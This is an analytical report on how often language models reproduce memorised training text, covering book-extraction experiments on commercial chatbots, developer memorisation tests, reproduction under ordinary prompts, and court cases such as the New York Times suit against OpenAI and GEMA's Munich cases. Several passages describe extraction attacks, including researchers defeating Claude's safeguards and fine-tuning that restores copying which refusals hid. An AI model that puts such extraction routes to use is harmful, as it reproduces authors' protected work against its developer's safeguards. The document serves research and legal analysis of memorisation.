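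Extracting a near-complete copy of *1984* from Claude cost about $113, and extracting 2.0% of *Beloved* cost about $189. The second phase for all twelve books cost roughly $1,280 with Claude and produced four near-complete copies, or about $320 for each. Someone who didn't know which books would work would have to pay for the failures too. Gemini's run on *Harry Potter* cost only $2.44.

### The best run and the average run

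For most combinations of system, book and settings, the researchers report the single run that extracted the most text. That suits their question of whether extraction is possible, but it is weaker evidence that someone else could expect the same result.

For Gemini, the researchers tried several values of three settings on *Harry Potter*, kept the combination with the highest recall and used it for the main results on every book. The reported run on *Harry Potter* cost $2.44, but all their Gemini runs on that book together cost $171.26, 70 times as much. They also ran nine combinations on each of the other books and found that recall could vary considerably. The best combination for *Harry Potter* was not the best for *The Great Gatsby*.

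Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that one of nine combinations recovers 74% of a book and the other eight recover 10% each, for an average of 17%. A user who picks settings at random has only a one in nine chance of recovering most of the book, so the average is a better guide for them than the best run. But someone who has read the study can use the best combination, and the average understates how much they would recover.

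Neither figure measures how often the winning combination works when repeated. A temperature of zero removes most but not all of the randomness, and GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request that it granted at other times. The best of several runs may also be partly due to luck. To support a claim of robust probability, a tester would have to fix the settings, repeat the whole run and report the share of runs that reached a stated recall. That share is more useful than average recall, because an average of 50% could come from recovering half the book in every run or the whole book in half the runs.

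The stopping rule can also favour success. The researchers raised Claude's limit from 600 requests to 1,000 for *The Hobbit* after seeing that it was still reproducing the book. This is a sensible way to find out how much can be extracted, but it makes *The Hobbit* hard to compare with books that had the lower limit.

ChatGPT's web application may behave differently from the developer interface. In an early trial, the application returned the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which the researchers couldn't reliably get through the developer interface. One trial isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it is a reason not to assume that consumer products reproduce less memorised text.

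Public reports about newer models can contain much less evidence. *Gemini-3-flash-preview Returning Verbatim Training Data* (simon_farmer, 2026), a post on Google's developer forum, reports long matches in several languages but gives no example and no count of attempts. The post is at most a claim that somebody saw such matches.

### What developers measure

Developers can test a model on passages they know were in its training data. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), Google runs the usual 50-token test on about a million such passages from across its datasets. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) defines the resulting memorisation rate as the share of all outputs that match the training data.

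In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reports that this model family reproduces long memorised text at a "much lower rate" than earlier models, and that it found no personal information in the outputs that matched. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, a member of the family, returned about three-quarters of *Harry Potter*.

Both results can be right, since an average rate is a poor guide to any one book. Google's sample may not have included *Harry Potter*. Suppose the training data has ten trillion tokens, or 100 billion passages of 100 tokens. A random sample of a million passages has about a 1% chance of including anything from a given copy of a 100,000-token novel. Google spreads its sample evenly across datasets, which could raise that chance for books. Famous passages are also more likely to be sampled because they appear in many documents.

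The rate also depends on how close a match has to be. For Gemma 3, approximate matches were on average about 24 times as common as exact ones. The near matches for *The Great Gatsby* described earlier often differed from the book only in the spacing around a dash, though the Gemini 2.5 report calls approximate memorisation a less severe form. The report finds that it is falling too.

VaultGemma is an open model that Google trained with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one training example can affect the weights. Google detected no memorisation in it. Finding no matches in a million random passages would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate for prompts of this kind is below about three in a million. A result of zero applies only to the prompts tested, and other researchers have since obtained real personal information from VaultGemma with very short prompts. They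 couldn't confirm that this information came from the training data, because they didn't have that data.

### Reproduction under ordinary requests

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested how much existing text chatbots reproduce when people ask for something new. They gave 3,696 prompts for tasks such as a travel blog, a film review or a tutorial to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They then searched ten terabytes of web text for every stretch of at least 50 characters in the answers, and discounted words that the prompt had supplied.

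On average, between 7% and 15% of a model's text lay in such stretches. A 50-character stretch is only about nine words long. Some of the matches were distinctive and others were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

Two comparisons help separate copying from common phrasing. Stories and explanations that people wrote for the same prompts overlapped with the web less than the models' did, and the median human text had no match. Film reviews were an exception, because some reviewers had plagiarised older ones. The models' news articles also had almost twice as much overlap when they covered events before the end of training as when they covered later events. Memorisation therefore seems to explain a good part of the overlap, but far from all of it.

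Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, roughly half the length of the usual 50-token test, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters. The study has only about 50,000 answers, so the second figure is based on just a few of them. If the same rate held for a service with a million requests a day, about 100 of its daily answers would contain a copied passage of that length. Many of the longest matches were code, but they also included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. Instructing the models to avoid existing text reduced the average overlap, by about ten percentage points for the Llama models, but matches of 600 to 700 characters still occurred.

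In the same study, Aerni and colleagues searched about 73,000 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found similar overlap for 50-character stretches. These conversations involved even older models than the main tests did, but they are still better evidence about typical use than any test that starts from the text of a book.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ordinary and targeted prompts. They used three open models with public training data, so they could check every output against the model's full training set. They generated ten outputs for each prompt.

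| Prompt | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more | Prompts with at least one such output in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| Unseen sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |

The ranges cover different combinations of model and training data. If every prefix in the bottom row had the same q of 9%, about 61% of them would have produced a match within ten outputs. At most 35.9% did, so some prefixes must be much more likely than others to produce a match. Repeated sampling helps mainly someone who has found one of those prefixes.

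Barmina and colleagues summarise the comparison in a propensity score,

ordinary rate / (ordinary rate + targeted rate),

which is 0.5 when both kinds of prompt reproduce equally often. For the long matches after natural sentences, it was between 0.035 and 0.220. The score is relative, so a model with rates of 1% and 9% gets the same 0.1 as one with rates of 0.001% and 0.009%. It can also exceed 0.5. With no prompt at all, 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs contained a long match, mostly coding exercises and other code, compared with about 9% after a training prefix.

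All three were base models, with no training as chatbots. Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the rates to chatbots without testing, since further training could raise or lower them. They also left out requests that name a book or its author without quoting the book, though curious readers might well make such requests.

### Users who fine-tune a model

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) points out that a fine-tuned model is no longer the product that everyone else uses. The long passages that fine-tuned models have produced are therefore not evidence of what an ordinary customer will see, but they can still be evidence of what refusals conceal. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced books and the chatbot version hardly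 did, but that fine-tuning the chatbot version restored most of the copying.

Cooper, who also took part in the tests of the four commercial systems, argues that any study of extraction from a product should report its cost, because cost affects whether the attack is practical. Cooper estimates that Liu and colleagues' outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, plus around $300 for fine-tuning. Cooper asks why anyone would spend hundreds of dollars on scattered fragments of a book they could buy.

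This is a good objection to the idea that people would replace books in this way, but it is weaker when someone wants only one passage. The $11,500 works out to about 57 cents per excerpt for 100 attempts, across 81 books with about 250 excerpts each. After paying for the fine-tuning, a user with a summary of a single page could afford many attempts to generate that page.

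## What courts have made of rate and closeness

In copyright suits against AI developers, rights holders argue that models store their works and reproduce them. Developers reply that models store no copies, and that reproduction is a rare fault people provoke with unusual prompts.

### A stored copy or a rare fault

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Liu and colleagues quote this alongside a similar statement from Google. In a January 2024 reply to the New York Times, OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug". In its running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation".

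OpenAI's two positions are harder to hold together than they look. Its claim of "tens of thousands of attempts" for 100 examples comes to between 200 and 900 attempts each. If all the attempts at an example had used the same prompt, q would have been roughly 0.1% to 0.5%, for outputs several paragraphs long. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues treat a q of 0.1% for just 50 tokens as evidence of memorisation. So a figure meant to show that copying is rare would also suggest that the model had stored the articles. (The newspaper probably varied its prompts, so the real values of q are unknown.)

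The publishers also argue that OpenAI's copying of whole articles to train its models was unlawful in itself, whatever the models output, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025) reports that book authors suing OpenAI call the outputs a "separate, independent basis" for infringement.

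### Which question the evidence answers

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that any claim about copied output has three parts: a prompt, an output and a probability. "The model reproduces Times articles" could mean that it completes an article when given the first paragraphs, or that it recites one when asked about the news. The copied text could be a sentence or a page, and it could appear in one attempt in two or one in a million. Opposing lawyers can therefore both make true claims about the same model if they have different prompts, outputs or probabilities in mind.

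How much each part matters depends on the legal question.

| Question | Most useful evidence | What a low q means |
|---|---|---|
| Do the weights contain a copy? | q compared with its value for similar unseen text | Little, if q is still far above that value |
| Does an output infringe? | The output itself, compared with the protected parts of the work | Little for that output, though there will be fewer like it |
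| Who is responsible for the output? | What the user typed and wanted, and what the developer knew and did | Something, depending on why q is low |
| Do outputs replace the original? | How many people get copies, how complete and costly these are, and what happens to sales | A great deal |

Whether a close match infringes copyright also depends on what was copied, which edit distance does not measure. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts in it. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) points out that the works in the Times case include sports results from 1941 and a list of snowfall totals in Colorado. A model could reproduce such a list exactly without infringing, whereas a shorter passage of distinctive prose might infringe.

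### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The Times's suit is now one of about a dozen that a federal court in Manhattan is hearing together. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the main issues without a trial. The central issue is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He had not yet ruled as of mid-November.

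The newspaper's original exhibits showed that GPT-4 could reproduce long passages from the newspaper's articles, but not how often it did so. OpenAI's September brief describes four later tests that give counts.

| Test | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of real conversations | Whatever users typed in 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions |
| OpenAI's expert, ordinary prompts | Prompts about 710 randomly chosen works, with over 68,000 outputs | None |
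| OpenAI's expert, adversarial prompts | Over 9,400 prompts aimed at 19 works | On average, 2.3% of a work's text |
| Publishers' experts, forced extraction | Over 250 million prompts, including to non-public models | Some text from under 2.6% of works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

The search of conversations is the best evidence so far of what ordinary users receive. It found a rate of about one in 833,000, and OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates. The longest verbatim matches it mentions are 29 and 43 words, close to the roughly 37 words in a 50-token passage. None of these users received anything close to a whole article verbatim, although a search for verbatim text can miss a longer copy with small changes.

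The rate is less reassuring for an operator of ChatGPT's size. OpenAI says over a billion people use its models each week. If each of them had one conversation a week and the rate still held, about 1,200 people a week would receive text copied from these publishers.

The rate also depends on which conversations one counts. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were unrelated to their claims about outputs. That leaves at most 2,000, and 24 out of 2,000 is 1.2%. The rate across all conversations is the right one for estimating lost sales, but a publisher who wants to know what happens when someone asks for its articles needs the rate among people who ask.

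Like any average over a large collection, the test of 710 random works can hide a small share of works that ChatGPT readily reproduces. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If ChatGPT would readily reproduce one in 1,000 of these, or 10,800 in all, a random sample of 710 would still have a 49% chance of containing none of them. The test also produced only about 96 outputs per work, so finding no copies is compatible with a q of up to 3% for any one work.

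The three publishers' tests used over 250 million prompts for 10.8 million works, which is only about 23 prompts per work if spread evenly. Under 2.6% of the works yielded text. That small share could still be as many as 280,000 works if the publishers own nearly all of the 10.8 million. They argue that damages should be counted per article, which would make the number of works matter more than the percentage.

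OpenAI compares the 4.4% with an earlier case about Google Books, in which the authors' side extracted 16% of a book from search snippets and Google still won. The comparison helps OpenAI on market harm. But 4.4% is an average, so the model could have returned 44 words from every 1,000-word article, or one article in 23 complete and nothing from the rest.

Some of the publishers' claims concern ChatGPT's web browsing, where the text comes from a page the system has just fetched. A high rate of copying there would not be evidence of memorisation, but the copying could still infringe copyright. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation takes roughly this view in its brief. The Foundation thinks the training is probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

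### The dispute over the sample

The 24 cases are only as reliable as the sample they came from. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million after OpenAI objected to the cost. OpenAI then resisted handing those over, citing its users' privacy, until January 2026, when Stein upheld an order to do so.

In July the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the suit began, some in breach of a court order, and replaced about 10% of the conversations chosen for the sample. The first version OpenAI delivered had 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge called it "unusable". A later version had fewer, but the publishers say it still hides names and web addresses they needed for their searches.

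The replacements alone are unlikely to have changed the number of reproductions much. The original 20 million conversations would have contained twice as many only if the two million missing ones had contained reproductions at about 11 times the rate of the others. The wider deletions are a more serious problem, because they included chats that users had chosen to delete or not to save. People trying to get round a paywall may have been more likely to make those choices, but nobody can now check whether they were.

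MediaPost reports that, according to the publishers, OpenAI responded to the suit by adding "blocks and filters" aimed specifically at their works. If so, tests on the filtered product would underestimate what earlier users could obtain, and would be even less informative about the weights.

The deletions may also have made it impossible to settle the argument over "tens of thousands of attempts". The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI searched its developer interface records for the newspaper's 100 examples soon after the suit began, and later destroyed nearly all of those records. The lost records might have shown how many times the newspaper tried each prompt.

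### Fifty words in Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, ruled that Meta's use of 13 authors' books to train its Llama models was fair use. Experts had used prompts designed to make the models reproduce the books. According to the ruling, no model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books or any meaningful part of them.

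A limit on the length of copied text is different from a low q. A model might produce the same 50 words on every attempt and never copy more, which would be good evidence of memorisation but very poor evidence of lost sales. The limit is also informative only if the test let the model continue, because a test that generates 50 tokens at a time can't find a longer copy.

Cooper and colleagues' later measurements of Llama 3.1 70B fit the finding well for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but not for the book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff, because the model had memorised most of it. This makes the ruling a poor authority for the idea that Llama contains no copies. It doesn't contradict Chhabria's conclusion about what readers can get, because the prompts came from the books themselves.

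Chhabria also thought that the authors had relied on the wrong kind of harm. A model could flood the market with competing books that copy none of the authors' sentences. He suggested that this argument might often succeed if supported by evidence, but these authors had not provided any. Under that theory, q for any particular passage hardly matters. The decision covered only these 13 authors and left for later a claim about Meta's sharing of pirated files.

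The market question in the Times case also requires evidence beyond extraction tests. Cooper points out that a technical result about memorisation or extraction doesn't by itself establish that a copy can replace the original. OpenAI relies on the newspaper's rising revenue and on an economist's finding that people who started using ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' websites. It adds that two-thirds of the Times works in the suit date from before 1981.

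### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The prompts were simple questions, such as asking for the words of a named song, and contained none of the lyrics. ChatGPT returned much of the lyrics, sometimes with errors. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA, though the judgment was open to appeal.

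The court held that the models' weights contained the lyrics, and that this was already a copy under German law even though the weights are only numbers. It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the models' output to match them by coincidence. That inference is safe for whole verses without a formal negative control, but not for a single line of stock phrases.

This court case comes closest to showing robust probability, because the prompts were so ordinary. Confirming it would require a count of attempts. If all nine songs had appeared on the first try, the 95% interval for their average q would start at 66%. If it had taken 100 tries per song to get one copy of each, the interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.9%. Neither the finding about the weights nor the finding that those outputs infringed depends on the number of attempts.

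In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose model generates music. The court found infringement in the training, in the model itself, in making the model available and in its outputs, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work inexactly. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno owes damages, and The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the company may no longer produce close imitations of the six songs in the case.

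The comparison with a JPEG is reasonable for a work that the model produces whenever someone asks for it. It is less so for a passage with a q of 10^−21, which no one will ever receive, although such a passage may still count as memorised. The Freelance notes that the Munich court contradicted a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's suit against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The British court had held that a model that doesn't store the works is not an infringing copy. The two courts disagreed partly about what a model is, so measuring q would not necessarily have resolved their disagreement.

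### Whether many attempts make the user responsible

OpenAI argued in Munich that its users were responsible for the lyrics because their prompts produced them. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models, and a simple question did not determine the words of the answer. OpenAI has a better factual basis for this argument in the Times case, since it says the publishers' experts relied on non-public models and on settings that the consumer version of ChatGPT doesn't offer.

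The number of attempts is a weak reason to shift responsibility to the user. Suppose an ordinary question has a q of one in 10,000. One user who asks it 10,000 times will get one copy on average, and 10,000 users who each ask once will also get one between them on average. Persistence changes who receives the copy, but it doesn't put the text into the model or make any single answer more likely to contain it. A user who set out to get a copy may well be at fault too, but that doesn't excuse the copies that reach people who weren't looking for one.

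A high q doesn't necessarily make the developer liable either. In 2008 the appeals court that covers New York considered a case about a cable company that let customers record programmes on the company's remote machines. The system produced a copy every time a customer asked for one, yet the court held that the customer rather than the company made the copy, because the customer chose the programme and gave the order.

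The user's contribution is a better guide to responsibility than the number of attempts. A user who pastes in an article and asks the model to repeat it has supplied all of the copied text, while one who types only the first paragraph leaves the model to supply the rest. A user who defeats a safeguard, as the researchers who extracted whole books from Claude had to, bears more of the responsibility than one who asks a plain question.

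The effort may also be needed only once, because after one person tries thousands of prompts and publishes the one that works, the next person needs a single attempt. A developer that learns of such a prompt and leaves it working can hardly keep citing the first person's thousands of failures. The News Plaintiffs make a similar argument about knowledge. They allege that OpenAI had built a filter against regurgitation and had collected 78 million conversations for its own evaluations by June 2023, before any of them sued.
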